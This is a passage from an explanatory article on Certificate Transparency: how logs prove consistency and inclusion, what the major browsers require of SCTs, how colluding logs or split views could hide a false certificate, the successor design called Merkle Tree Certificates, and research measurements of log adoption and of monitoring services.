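The first calculation shows that N12 and L3 come from the old log. The second uses the same two hashes to compute the new log's root hash, so the first three entries must be unchanged. A consistency proof for a log of n entries needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, which for a billion entries is 31 hashes, or 992 bytes.

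Investigators could not rule out that the intruder at DigiNotar had restored an old backup of the logs. Requiring a consistency proof would reveal such a rollback to anyone who had kept a later top value, because no valid proof could show that the restored log contained every entry covered by that value. This protection depends on outsiders keeping old values, and it does not work if each reader receives a different version of the log.

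The successor to the 2013 protocol kept the same tree. Laurie and colleagues let logs choose among hash functions and allowed servers to send an inclusion proof along with an SCT. Under the old protocol, a precertificate and its final certificate shared a serial number that was supposed to be unique. The new version removed this conflict by replacing the poisoned precertificate with a format that is not a certificate. It formally made the 2013 version obsolete in December 2021, but browsers still follow the old version, according to Mozilla's developer documentation. Participants in a forum thread, *Certificate Transparency versions and status of CTv2*, attributed this to Google and Apple, which both required logs to support the 2013 version.

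### Who can check whom

The system has four main roles, and they differ in how closely outsiders can check them.

A certificate authority decides whether to issue a certificate, and anyone can check its decisions by reading the logs. The logs show each certificate the authority submitted and the chain linking that certificate to the authority. An intruder at the authority can delete the authority's records, as happened at DigiNotar, but can't delete the copies in logs run by other organisations.

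The log records certificates whether or not they should have been issued. Anyone holding an SCT can ask for an inclusion proof once the merge delay has passed. If the log can't provide one, its signature on the SCT is evidence that it broke its commitment to add the certificate. Browser makers also test logs continually. Google asks operators to accept a special root certificate so that it can submit test certificates and measure how long the log takes to add them. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a system that checks availability, inclusion and consistency close to real time, with Chrome's security engineers taking turns to respond to problems. Apple and Google both require logs to be available 99% of the time, which allows more than three days of downtime a year.

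A monitor reads the logs on behalf of people who want to know about new certificates. Under the protocol, it first downloads all the entries, recomputes the top value and compares it with the signed one. Each time the log publishes a new top value, the monitor fetches the new entries and checks that the tree has only grown. A monitor therefore checks both the authorities and the log, but the protocol contains no check on the monitor. A domain owner who hears nothing can't tell whether there was nothing to report or the monitor missed an entry without using a second monitor or reading the logs directly.

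The browser enforces the SCT requirement. It can detect a forged SCT, but during the visit it cannot tell whether the log will add the certificate as a genuine SCT promises. It could ask the log for an inclusion proof later, but the request would reveal which site the user had visited. The Certificate Transparency project had written on its website that it expected most auditing of logs to happen inside browsers. At the end of 2023, Rescorla knew of no major browser that fetched inclusion proofs by default, although Chrome checked a small sample of SCTs against Google's own records.

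Site owners and users have no comparable way to check the browser maker, which writes the rules and chooses which logs to accept. The logs gave browser makers another list to control, but they did not create a new dependency, because site owners and users already relied on browser makers for the list of trusted authorities and for software updates.

### What Chrome, Safari and Firefox require

The three browsers now have very similar rules, though they adopted them at different times.

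| Browser | SCTs for certificates valid up to 180 days | SCTs for longer-lived certificates | Separate log operators | Start of the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2 | 3 | At least 2 | Certificates issued after 30 April 2018 |
| Safari and other Apple software | 2 | 3 | At least 2 | Certificates issued after 15 October 2018 |
| Firefox | 2 | 3 | 2 for certificates valid up to 180 days | Version 135 on desktops (February 2025), version 145 on Android |

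Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires at least one of the SCTs inside a certificate to come from a log that Chrome still accepts when the user visits the site. The others can come from logs that have since retired, provided that they issued the SCTs before retiring. The failure of one log therefore does not break every site that used it.

At first Chrome also required one SCT to come from a log run by Google, so authorities could not sell a certificate that worked in Chrome without using Google's service. For certificates issued from 15 April 2022, Chrome dropped this condition and instead required SCTs from logs run by two separate operators (O'Brien, 2022, *Chrome CT Policy Update*).

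Apple's requirement applies to connections made by apps as well as to Safari, according to DigiCert, one of the largest certificate authorities. Apple's current numbers date from April 2021 and appear in *Apple's Next CT Policy Update*, a post by Apple's Clint Wilson (2021). The policy limits how many SCTs from one operator count towards the total, though Apple did not enforce that limit in software at first. The post also defined a day as exactly 86,400 seconds. This proved necessary because some authorities had read "180 days" as six calendar months, Hardenize reported, and were issuing certificates that lasted slightly too long for their two SCTs.

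Mozilla had supported logs for years without requiring them. One obstacle was Chrome's preference for Google's logs. Mozilla engineer Keeler explained in *implement updated certificate transparency policy* that Firefox could adopt a requirement once other browsers stopped demanding SCTs from a particular operator. In its announcement, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, Mozilla told site owners that sites that worked in Chrome and Safari should also work in Firefox.

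Mozilla also still relies on Google for its list of logs. *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (Wilson, 2025) confirmed that Firefox recognises the logs on the list kept by Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. At the end of 2023 that list had only six operators: Google, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Sectigo, Let's Encrypt and TrustAsia. The two required operators must therefore come from a small group, most of which also issue certificates.

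All these rules have exceptions. Companies can switch off the requirement for internal sites on computers they manage. Chrome also stops enforcing it if the browser hasn't received a fresh list of logs for 70 days, because an old browser would otherwise reject certificates that used only newer logs. A badly outdated copy of Chrome can therefore accept an unlogged certificate.

### Why authorities comply

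Authorities had little reason to start logging voluntarily. As Rescorla points out, an authority that logs its certificates does not make its customers safer, because an attacker can get a certificate from another authority. Logging mostly makes the authority's own mistakes easier to find, which is hard to sell to customers.

Browsers could change this because customers buy certificates so that browsers will accept their sites. A certificate that triggers a warning in Chrome is useless to most shops, and an authority that sold such certificates would soon lose its customers. Google therefore did not need inspectors or fines to enforce its policy. It stated on its policy page that an unlogged certificate would fail to validate, but did not count issuing one as a violation of Chrome's rules for authorities.

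The threat was credible only once most certificates had SCTs. If Chrome had refused a large part of the web in 2013, users would have switched browsers, so Google began with a small group of certificates. From 2015, Chrome expected SCTs for extended validation certificates, which involve stricter identity checks. By then, authorities responsible for more than 94% of certificates had agreed to include SCTs in them. Chrome extended the requirement to certificates from the authority Symantec, and then in 2018 to all publicly trusted certificates. Putting SCTs inside certificates helped because an authority could start logging without asking its customers to change their servers.

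The refusal still affects authorities that make honest mistakes. New logs accept only certificates that expire within a fixed period, so authorities must switch to new logs twice a year. In one week at the end of 2025, 16 authorities got the change wrong and issued certificates that some or all major browsers rejected, according to agwa.name's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025). Visitors to their customers' sites saw a message that the connection was not private. Such an authority has a strong reason to correct the error quickly, even if no root store complains.

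Authorities could still issue unlogged certificates for software that did not check for SCTs, such as software on a company's own devices. DigiCert offered customers this option, but according to its support pages, the option ends in June 2026 because a new Chrome policy requires every publicly trusted certificate to be logged. If so, Chrome will still reject unlogged certificates, and issuing them will also break the rules.

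### What the logs promise

Any certificate that an up-to-date browser accepts should become publicly visible within the merge delay. Logging does not establish that the certificate is genuine. A log checks only the chain of signatures, so a false certificate from a trusted authority receives its SCTs as easily as a real one.

The design does not prevent an attacker from using a false certificate before anyone objects. An intruder who obtained one at ten in the morning could start intercepting traffic a minute later, while a log with a 24-hour merge delay might not show the entry until the next day. The site's monitor would then have to find the entry, someone would have to read its alert, and the authority would have to revoke the certificate. Even then, the revocation would protect only users whose browsers learned of it. Newer logs with a one-minute merge delay shorten only the first of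 these waits.

The designers considered a stricter version, in which a log would give its proof only after monitors had seen the new certificate and had time to act. Site owners could then have stopped a false certificate before anyone used it. But every legitimate renewal would also have had to wait, and certificate authorities had already rejected a shorter delay.

The DigiNotar attack illustrates the value of the weaker promise. If browsers had required SCTs in 2011, the intruder would have had to submit the false google.com certificate to logs that DigiNotar did not run. Google could have found it there within a day, more than three weeks before the mass interception began, and deleting the record at DigiNotar would have made no difference. A small Dutch company whose name the intruder had used would have had the same warning only if someone had been searching the logs for that name.

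## What a dishonest or broken log could hide

Browsers accept a log's promise to add a certificate without seeing the entry in the tree, because certificate authorities would not make customers wait. In a second post on Educated Guesswork, from the end of 2023, Eric Rescorla argues that this gives Certificate Transparency "totally different and much weaker security properties" than a system in which browsers check the log itself.

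### An authority and two logs acting together

Rescorla starts from a system with three steps. Authorities publish every certificate, site owners look for any they did not order, and browsers refuse a certificate unless they have proof that it was published. If browsers did not refuse unpublished certificates, a dishonest authority could publish its ordinary certificates and keep a false one secret. SCTs weaken this last step because browsers accept a log's promise to publish the certificate instead of proof that it was published.

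Suppose an authority and two log operators work together against an online shop. The authority signs a false certificate for the shop, valid for 90 days. Each operator signs an SCT for it but never adds the certificate to its tree. A customer's browser finds a chain to a trusted root and SCTs from two separate operators, so it shows no warning. The shop's monitor downloads both logs, recomputes their top values and finds them correct, because a tree that lacks one certificate is still valid. The two SCTs are evidence against the operators, but they are inside a certificate that only the victims receive.

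The browser could require an inclusion proof for any certificate older than the merge delay. But the conspirators choose the dates, so they can always make the false certificate look newly issued.

The six operators on Chrome's list at the end of 2023 formed 15 possible pairs, and any trusted certificate authority could supply the false certificate. An operator that also issued certificates would need only one partner. The partner need not be willing, because an intruder who steals a log's signing key can use it to sign SCTs.

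This is still much harder than the attack on DigiNotar, where the intruder had to control only one company. Rescorla accepts that the logs are beneficial, and adds that many problems at authorities are mistakes that nobody is trying to hide. Outsiders can find those as long as authorities log their certificates, whether or not browsers check SCTs.

Rescorla objects to the claim, made in both versions of the protocol, that the logs are "untrusted". He regards an SCT as a countersignature, which confirms only that a log has received the certificate. If browsers rely on nothing more, he argues, operators could publish certificates as a plain list and drop the tree of hashes, which is what makes logs difficult to run. Ryan Hurst, who had worked on security at Google, replied that Chrome does check whether logs include the certificates they promised to include, and that this had allowed Google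 to relax its rules on which logs authorities must use. Rescorla revised his post and partly agreed, but noted that this makes Google the guarantor.

### Two readers with different trees

A browser that asked for an inclusion proof would detect that the certificate was missing from the log. A dishonest operator could respond with a split view, showing different log contents to different readers.

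Suppose the log has four entries and everyone agrees on its top value, T4. The operator builds two versions of the next four entries. The shop's monitor gets a version in which entry 5 is a bakery's certificate, while the victim's browser gets one in which entry 5 is a false certificate for the shop. Entries 6 to 8 are the same in both. An asterisk marks the hashes that differ.

| | Shop's monitor | Victim's browser |
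|---|---|---|
| Entry 5 | Bakery's certificate | False certificate for the shop |
| Signed top value | T8 = node(T4, N58) | T8* = node(T4, N58*) |
| Proof that the log only grew from T4 | N58 | N58* |
| Proof that entry 5 is in the log | L6, N78, T4 | L6, N78, T4 |

Every proof is valid. The monitor recomputes T8 from all eight entries and finds no certificate for the shop. The browser combines the hash of the false certificate with L6, N78 and T4 and gets T8*, as it should. An inclusion proof connects an entry to the top value the reader holds, and a consistency proof connects an older top value to that same value, so neither can reveal that someone else holds a different one.

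The operator has to stop the two readers from ever comparing top values, because no later tree can contain both versions of entry 5. If they compare top values for trees of the same size, they will have the log's signature on two different trees, which only the operator or someone with its key could have produced. If the trees differ in size, the readers can ask for a consistency proof between them, which the operator will be unable to give.

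### Gossip, audits and witnesses

Under the original protocol, all clients were expected to "gossip", meaning exchange top values, but the method was left to a later document. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, worked on one but abandoned it. Rescorla knew of no browser that had implemented gossip. Browsers have no ordinary reason to contact each other and no obvious way to do it. Messaging apps have both, and Apple uses gossip in iMessage to protect a similar log of users' keys. Monitors can also compare top values among themselves, but this does not expose an operator who shows the second tree only to victims.

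Engineers also looked for ways to give browsers inclusion proofs without revealing which sites people visit. Chrome's developers considered fetching them through the domain name system, whose servers already know which sites a user looks up, but seem to have dropped the idea. Websites could have sent the proofs, perhaps inside OCSP responses, but few adopted the necessary technique. A website might also have had a proof for the four o'clock tree when the browser knew only the five o'clock top value. To fix this, Rescorla and Richard Barnes worked on a more predictable schedule for top values, but by the time the details were ready, there was little interest in changing the system.

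Chrome instead audits SCTs from a small sample of its users' connections. The method depends on the user's setting for Safe Browsing, a feature that warns about dangerous sites. With the default setting, Chrome asks Google about an SCT from each sampled connection in a way that hides it among many others. If Google should have a record of the SCT but doesn't, Chrome uploads the certificate, its SCTs and the site's name. With enhanced protection, Chrome uploads these details for the sampled connections without checking with Google first. Chrome doesn't audit SCTs for users who turn Safe Browsing off.

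Sampling works better against large attacks than small ones. Suppose that Chrome checks one connection in 10,000, an invented rate. DigiNotar's status server answered about 650,000 requests for the false Google certificate, and if each had been a Chrome connection, the audit would have checked about 65 of them. An attacker who intercepted only 100 connections would face a much smaller risk:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^100 ≈ 0.01

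That is a 1% chance that Chrome checks any of them. An attacker who controls a victim's network may also be able to block the report to Google, and a government that controls a country's internet could probably do so. Even a successful audit comes after the victim has accepted the certificate. Outsiders can't repeat the audit, because the SCTs go to Google.

Because browsers require SCTs from separate operators, more organisations must fail before an attack can stay hidden, but the requirement does not help reveal the attack if they do.

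Independent parties called witnesses guard against split views. Each witness remembers the last top value it saw from a log. When the log grows, the witness asks for a consistency proof and countersigns the new top value only if the proof is valid. Readers reject any top value without enough witness signatures.

The required number matters. Suppose that there are five witnesses and readers require two signatures. A dishonest operator could show one tree to two witnesses and a different tree to another two, and collect enough signatures for both. If readers require three signatures, any two groups of three have at least one witness in common, and that witness would have to sign two contradictory trees. In general, any two groups of k witnesses out of n have at least 2k − n members in common. The scheme therefore withstands f dishonest witnesses as long as:

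2k − n > f

Browser rules for today's logs require a minimum number of SCTs and operators, but not witness signatures. Witnesses also would not catch a log that failed to include a certificate it had promised to include, because they check the tree and never see the SCTs. Browsers would still need inclusion proofs to find out whether a particular certificate was in the tree.

### How real logs have failed

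The best-known log failures have involved technical faults or break-ins, though a successful conspiracy would have gone undetected. In May 2020 DigiCert announced that intruders had gained access to the signing key of one of its logs, CT2, through a flaw in Salt, a program for managing servers. DigiCert did not think the intruders had used the key, but warned that any SCT the log issued after the break-in was suspect.

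A thief with the exposed CT2 key could have signed SCTs for certificates that the log never stored. Browser makers could reject SCTs dated after the break-in, but the thief could backdate them because the signer sets the date. Chrome limits this danger by requiring at least one SCT from a log it still accepts. The thief would also have needed a false certificate from a trusted authority and a valid SCT from another log, which would normally have published the certificate.

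In 2021 Andrew Ayer, who runs a service that monitors logs, noticed that the entries in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log no longer produced the top value the log had signed. A single bit had changed in the hash of one entry, and the log had used the wrong hash to compute later top values, which it then signed. Correcting the hash would have made the tree inconsistent with those signatures, and nobody could construct a certificate to match the wrong hash. There was no sign that anyone had tried to hide a certificate, but the log could not recover, because its proofs fail in the same way after an accident as after tampering.

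According to Rescorla, another DigiCert log was retired in August 2023 after a bit changed in one entry. In November that year, an outage at a Cloudflare log kept thousands of certificates out of the tree beyond the merge delay. Google has also missed that deadline at least once.

Browser makers can retire a broken log without breaking the websites that used it. They set a cutoff date and keep counting SCTs the log issued before it, while authorities send new certificates to other logs and the old certificates expire. Longer-lived certificates require a third SCT, which gives them some extra protection because a log has more time to fail before they expire.

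Rescorla sees these failures as a serious drawback of a design whose checks browsers don't perform. One wrong bit ended the log because the records were in a tree, whereas in a plain list it would have damaged only one record. But the Yeti case also supports using a tree, because an outsider found the error from public data alone and could have found a deliberate change to a stored entry in the same way.

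### Certificates that contain proof of logging

Engineers are now replacing the promise with proof, mainly for a different reason. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge the signatures that websites use today, and the replacements, called post-quantum signatures, are much larger. *Merkle Tree Certificates* is the title both of the IETF draft by Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) and of a talk by Chrome's DeBlasio (2025), which between them give these sizes:

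| Signature method | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| P-256, common today | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
| RSA-2048, older | 256 bytes | 256 bytes |
| ML-DSA-44, post-quantum | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| ML-DSA-65, post-quantum | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes |

With ML-DSA-44, the signatures on a website's certificate and two SCTs would total 3 × 2,420 = 7,260 bytes. The whole handshake would exceed 10 kilobytes. Let's Encrypt cites Cloudflare research showing that a meaningful share of connections fail at that size. Logs would also have to store the larger keys and signatures.

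Merkle Tree Certificates reverse the order of issuing and logging. When an online shop asks for a certificate, the authority checks that the shop controls its domain and adds an entry to a log that the authority runs itself. It then signs the log's new state, affirming that it issued every entry in the tree. Other organisations, called cosigners, check that the log is operating correctly and add their own signatures. Some cosigners, called mirrors, also keep copies of the entries. The shop receives a certificate containing an inclusion proof and the cosignatures. The browser checks both, so it no longer needs SCTs.

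The draft also allows a smaller certificate with an inclusion proof but no signatures. Some states of the log, perhaps one an hour, become "landmarks". The browser maker checks them and sends their hashes to browsers in advance. The shop then only has to prove that its entry is in a tree whose hash the browser already trusts. The smaller certificate isn't available until the next landmark and works only in browsers with recent hashes, so websites also need the larger version.

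Log entries no longer contain signatures and replace public keys with their hashes. DeBlasio estimates that this makes entries about 100 times smaller than their post-quantum equivalents in today's logs. Mirrors hold identical copies, so monitors need to download each entry only once. Each certificate's position in the log becomes its serial number, so browsers can reject a certificate without knowing what it contains. This would have helped at DigiNotar, which struggled to revoke false certificates that were missing from its database. However, the draft lets authorities remove long-expired entries to save space, so anyone who wants a complete history will have to keep a copy.

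In the new design, a certificate needs proof that its entry is in the tree, so an authority can't give the shop a working certificate and leave the entry out. The browser no longer has to rely on an operator's promise to add the entry within a merge delay.

Split views remain a danger even if, as Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) claims, it will be impossible to issue a certificate without including it in a public tree. The inclusion proof shows that the certificate is in a tree, but not that the tree is the one monitors read. An authority could keep a second tree containing a false certificate and sign its top value too. Cosigners are there to prevent this, so a dishonest authority would need enough of them to collude.

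Much therefore depends on which cosigners browsers accept. DeBlasio listed several possible rules for Chrome. It could require signatures from two outside mirrors, or from one if the authority counted as a mirror itself. It could also require only its own cosignature, which would make certificates smaller but leave no independent mirrors. Users would then depend on Google to spot a second tree, much as they depend on it to audit SCTs today.

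The early experiment by Chrome and Cloudflare provides little evidence about whether independent cosigners would work, because it tested only the smaller certificates, without outside witnesses or mirrors. Google's servers checked the log's landmarks and sent the hashes to browsers. Cloudflare was not a publicly trusted authority, so a conventional certificate had to back each new one, which protected users during the test.

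In February 2026 Google set out the next stages. In the first quarter of 2027, it intends to invite organisations that ran an accepted log before 1 February 2026 to help start public issuance. In the third quarter it plans to admit more authorities to a new root store that accepts only Merkle Tree Certificates. Google wants future applicants to first prove their reliability by running mirrors. It also wants continuous checks by outsiders to replace yearly audits, which did not prevent the DigiNotar breach.

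The technical standard was still unfinished in late 2026. IETF's *PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures (plants)* lists version 08 of the draft, dated 1 November, as a working document. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* reports that compatibility tests were under way, that most other major browsers had announced support, and that certificates should be available very early in 2027. Let's Encrypt planned a test service for late 2026 and full production in 2027. *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Cloudflare aims to start production in the first quarter of 2027. At the end of September, its applications to the Chrome, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla root stores were pending. If they are approved, another log operator will be a trusted authority.

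*Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026) describes Apple's own rules, which require three cosignatures and a validity period of seven days. If an authority and its cosigners hid a false certificate, they could use it for only seven days before having to issue another.

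## Measurements of who logs and who watches

Browsers still depend on SCTs while engineers prepare the replacement. Researchers have measured how many sites the SCT requirement broke, what information about private networks the logs expose, and how often monitoring services miss certificates. Most of their data come from 2018 to 2020.

### Adoption and broken sites

In *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* (2019), Stark, Sleevi and colleagues studied whether the requirement had locked people out of legitimate websites. Most of the team worked at Google and had data that outsiders don't. They combined Chrome's usage statistics, which users can switch off, with records from Google's web crawler and detailed error reports from users who had agreed to send them.

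In the week ending 1 February 2018, 63.2% of Chrome's encrypted connections already met its rules on SCTs. Among the 10,000 most visited sites, 54.0% of those with a valid certificate complied, compared with 36.0% in a list of 1.9 million sites that Chrome users had visited. Few site owners seem to have chosen to comply. Of the compliant sites in the top 10,000, 42.4% used certificates that Cloudflare had obtained for them, and 26.8% used certificates from Symantec, whose new certificates Chrome already rejected if they lacked SCTs.

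Google announced its 2015 rule for extended validation certificates more than a year before it took effect, but most authorities began including SCTs only in the last month. Certificates without SCTs still worked, though Chrome no longer showed the company's name beside the address. Some authorities ignored this penalty. Verizon Cybertrust issued 8,556 extended validation certificates between January 2015 and July 2018 and included SCTs in only six.

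Chrome began refusing new certificates without SCTs in late July 2018. In the week ending 2 September, the rule applied to 42.6% of connections, and 99.5% of those complied. Chrome therefore blocked about 0.2% of all connections. Some of these connections would have carried only an image or a tracking script, so users would not always have noticed. Checking the SCTs took 1.9 milliseconds on average.

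The failures affected sites that people needed. The ten sites that caused the most SCT errors that week had no SCTs, and eight were government sites. Users clicked through 49.0% of SCT warnings, compared with 28.2% of all bypassable certificate warnings in Chrome. The warnings look nearly identical, so Stark and colleagues could not conclude that users clicked through more often because they thought the danger was smaller. If users reacted the same way to an unlogged certificate in a real attack, about half would continue, except on sites whose security settings prevent it.

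The team also read 75 threads about the error on Chrome's help forum. In 60% of them, someone suggested or tried a wrong solution, such as disabling antivirus software, and in 19% users reported that the site worked in another browser. Many of the posts resulted from a 2016 Chrome bug that made outdated copies reject sites whose certificates were properly logged. Switching browsers is less likely to help now that Safari and Firefox also require certificates to be logged.

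Chrome's statistics show the burden of the logging requirement, but they can't show how many attacks it prevented. They can't count intruders who decided against issuing a false certificate because Google would find it in a log.

### The view from outside Google

Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2018), in *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, measured adoption without Google's data. They recorded 26.5 billion outgoing encrypted connections from the University of California, Berkeley, between April 2017 and May 2018, and found SCTs in 32.6% of them, about half the share in Chrome's statistics. The difference may be because the Berkeley figure covers every program on the network, over a year and at one university.

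They also scanned the web in May 2018, starting from a list of 423 million domain names. Of the 42.8 million distinct certificates they collected, 68.7% contained SCTs. The share was much higher than in the Berkeley traffic because the scan counted each certificate once, however much traffic its site received, while large services dominate the traffic.

Only 16 certificates in their data contained invalid SCTs, and most of these came from small differences between the precertificate and the final certificate. GlobalSign issued 12 of the 16. Its software changed the order of the names in the final certificate, so the log's signature no longer matched. GlobalSign fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

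The concentration of entries in a few logs was more worrying. Let's Encrypt began logging precertificates in March 2018, adding more than two million entries a day, and sent them to only a few logs. Among the certificates in the scan that contained SCTs, 74% had one from Cloudflare's Nimbus 2018 log and 71% had one from Google's Icarus. The extra load caused faults at Nimbus and led to a discussion about disqualifying it.

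### How much there is to read

Anyone may run a monitor, but the volume of entries makes this hard for a small site. Li, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, counted 88 public logs in October 2018, of which 50 were still readable and accepted certificates that ordinary browsers trust. The 50 logs held 2.77 billion entries, many of them duplicates, which took up about 15 terabytes in total. Since June they had grown by 7.8 million entries, or 44 gigabytes, a day.

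A domain owner could then save some effort by reading only Google's nine accepted logs, because Chrome required every certificate to have an SCT from one of them. This still meant reading 28 gigabytes a day, and after Chrome dropped the requirement, an owner who read only those logs could miss certificates.

*Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that by 2022 the logs were receiving about 15 million entries a day, which is about 85 gigabytes at the average entry size that Li and colleagues measured. The much smaller entries planned for Merkle Tree Certificates would help owners who want to read the logs themselves.

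Most domain owners rely on a monitoring service instead. Sun and colleagues listed 12, of which ten were running and two, including Google's search service, had been suspended. Five of the running services let anyone search for a domain's certificates, and the other five only sent alerts to subscribers.

### Private names in public logs

Logging a certificate publishes the full name of every site it covers. These names can reveal what software a company uses, where its administrators log in, or what it is about to launch. In the logs of April 2018, Scheitle and colleagues found 8.2 million names beginning with "cpanel", a control panel for managing websites, and 256,000 beginning with "dev", which usually marks a test version.

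Some owners tried to avoid this exposure. Symantec offered an option that removed the private part of a name before logging, but several large public websites selected it by accident in 2016. Chrome rejected the resulting SCTs, and Stark and colleagues found that the option was still the main cause of SCT errors in early July 2018.

The logs also help people guess unlogged domain names. Scheitle and colleagues took the most common first parts of logged names, such as "mail" or "api", and attached them to other domains with the same kind of ending, which produced 210.7 million candidates. They looked up each candidate in the domain name system along with a random control name, because some domains answer requests for any name. The candidates received 80.3 million answers and the controls 61.5 million, so about 18.8 million guesses were probably real. Only 1.1 million of those appeared in a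 large existing database of names.

To find out who was reading the logs, the researchers obtained certificates for 11 made-up names, each with a random string of 12 characters, and did not publish the names outside the logs. They ran the name server for these domains themselves to record every lookup, and gave each name its own unused IPv6 address. They captured all traffic for about a month.

The first lookup of each of the 11 names came between 73 seconds and about three minutes after the name entered a log. The first web connection came one to two hours after logging for nine of the names, and more than a week after for the other two. Lookups for all 11 came from the networks of Google, Amazon and two hosting companies. Some of the log readers, such as a division of the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus, had an obvious legitimate interest. Google also runs a public lookup service, so the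 people behind the requests from its network could have been anywhere.

One machine, on a network known for ignoring abuse complaints, tried 30 ports, the numbered entry points through which a computer offers services. None of the other machines that connected gave the contact details or explanation that academic scanners normally provide, and the researchers concluded that some of the probing was probably malicious. The evidence for malice is thin, since they had only 11 names and nobody broke into anything. Traffic to the IPv6 addresses would have been the clearest sign of a scanner working directly from the logs, but none arrived apart from Let's Encrypt's routine check. The speed of the lookups is much stronger evidence that outsiders read the logs continuously. An administrator who gets a certificate before securing a new server has perhaps an hour before strangers connect to it.

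Defenders can use the same data. Scheitle and colleagues searched the logs for domain names that imitated Apple, PayPal, Microsoft, Google and eBay, and found more than 126,000 that appeared to be meant for phishing, in which a copied login page collects passwords. About 63,000 contained the string "appleid". They identified these names by pattern and by eye, so the count is of suspicious names rather than confirmed frauds.

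### Certificates that monitors missed

A site owner learns of a false certificate in a log only if a monitor finds it. Li and colleagues tested five search services: crt.sh, SSLMate, Censys, and those run by Google and Facebook. In a small first experiment, they obtained 102 certificates from Let's Encrypt for their own domains, so they knew what each search should return. Four services returned all 102 within eight hours of logging. Facebook's was still missing 21 after about four weeks.

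The main test covered the 1,000 most popular websites. Nobody has a complete list of these sites' certificates, so the researchers combined the results of all five services and counted what each one lacked. The best, Censys, missed 12.6% of the 382,051 certificates, and the worst, Google's, missed 52.3%. The comparison left out any certificate that all five missed.

A few very large domains distort these percentages. Amazon's hosting domain and the customer service company Zendesk together had more than 77,000 records, and SSLMate returned neither set because it restricted searches of the first and timed out on the second. Coverage of smaller sites was much better. Every service found the certificate for each of the 50 domains that had only one. Among sites ranked between 500,000 and one million, crt.sh, SSLMate and Censys each missed less than 1% of certificates.

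In *Reliability of Monitors*, a message to a mailing list about Certificate Transparency, Kimura (2023) asked whether anyone had fixed the problem. One reply was that users of a monitor can expect only what their contract promises. Andrew Ayer, SSLMate's founder, disputed the findings. He wrote that the researchers had read only the first of several pages of results, had used an undocumented address for his service, and had counted certificates that no browser would accept. He also wrote that they had counted precertificates as missing when his service had deliberately returned the matching final certificates. According to Ayer, the researchers could not name a single certificate meeting the browsers' rules that his service had missed. They corrected some of these points before publishing an extended version, but he thought problems remained.

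Ayer was defending his own product, but later evidence supports him. Sun and colleagues, a team that included several of the same researchers, queried six services about roughly 4,000 domains every day for 52 days in early 2020. They collected 964,050 distinct certificates. Their headline result, that services missed between 8.4% and 65.7%, counts a certificate as missed if a service failed to return it on even one day when it should have. The share that a service never returned is often far smaller:

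| Service | Missed in October 2018 (top 1,000 sites) | Missed at least once in early 2020 | Never returned in early 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 8.4% | 0% |
| Google | 52.3% | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Censys | 12.6% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 32.2% | 0% |
| Entrust | not tested | 64.5% | 53.7% |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 65.7% | 39.9% |

The table shows that SSLMate and crt.sh eventually returned everything, but it can't show whether a service improved, because the two tests used different sites and definitions. About four fifths of SSLMate's omissions came with an explicit error message, so a user would have known to try again. The team found no bugs in SSLMate.

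Faults in Facebook's and Entrust's services caused them to omit certificates. Facebook's service split long lists into pages and lost certificates between them. After the researchers reported this, Facebook limited each search to 10,000 results, starting with the oldest, so a search for microsoft.com returned only expired certificates. Entrust's limit of 5,000 results caused most of its omissions. Google corrected an error in its handling of precertificates, but told the researchers that its service was not a monitor in the protocol's sense and should not be used for deep security analysis.

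Delay was the other common cause. Logs usually added entries within minutes, but the services took longer to make them searchable. Nearly all late certificates appeared within two days at Google and SSLMate, six at crt.sh and 15 at Censys. Entrust found only a minority of new certificates and needed up to 34 days to find 99% of those. Most of these services would have been quick enough for the DigiNotar attack, which took more than three weeks to reach its mass phase. But an attacker who knew the certificate was in a public log would have reason to move faster.

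Such an attacker could also choose a certificate that a particular service handles badly. Browsers ignore case in domain names, but Entrust's search was case-sensitive, so a lowercase search would have missed a false certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" that would have worked in a browser. Censys failed to process 91% of certificates with name lists longer than 8,830 characters. Average omission rates therefore understate the danger from an attacker who knows these faults.

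Sun and colleagues propose programs called watchers, which send the same query to several monitors and compare the results. Checking one domain with all six services took 163 seconds and 1.2 megabytes of downloads, which a small shop could manage. A watcher can find a certificate that one service omitted, but only the shop knows whether it ordered that certificate. Neither team measured how often owners read their alerts or recognise a false certificate. Cloudflare, which offers a monitoring service, overlooked several false certificates for one of its own addresses.

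## Misissued certificates found in the logs, and what followed

Google, unlike Cloudflare, noticed when a certificate it had not ordered appeared in the logs in September 2015. The certificate came from an authority owned by Symantec, a security company that owned several of the best-known authorities. Google's complaint led to two successive investigations, and in 2018 Chrome stopped accepting any certificate from Symantec's old systems.

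### How Symantec lost the browsers' trust

On 14 September 2015, Symantec's Thawte authority signed a precertificate for google.com and www.google.com. Chrome had required logging for extended validation certificates since January, so the precertificate appeared in logs run by Google and DigiCert. Four days later, Google announced in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (2015) that it had neither requested nor authorised the certificate. Symantec explained that the certificate, which was valid for only one day, came from an internal test. Google had no reason to think that users had been at risk. Symantec still dismissed staff over it, as Markham (2015) noted in *Pre-cert misissuance*, a post to a Mozilla mailing list.

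Google found this certificate within four days, whereas in 2011 seven weeks passed between DigiNotar's first false Google certificate and the warning that exposed it.

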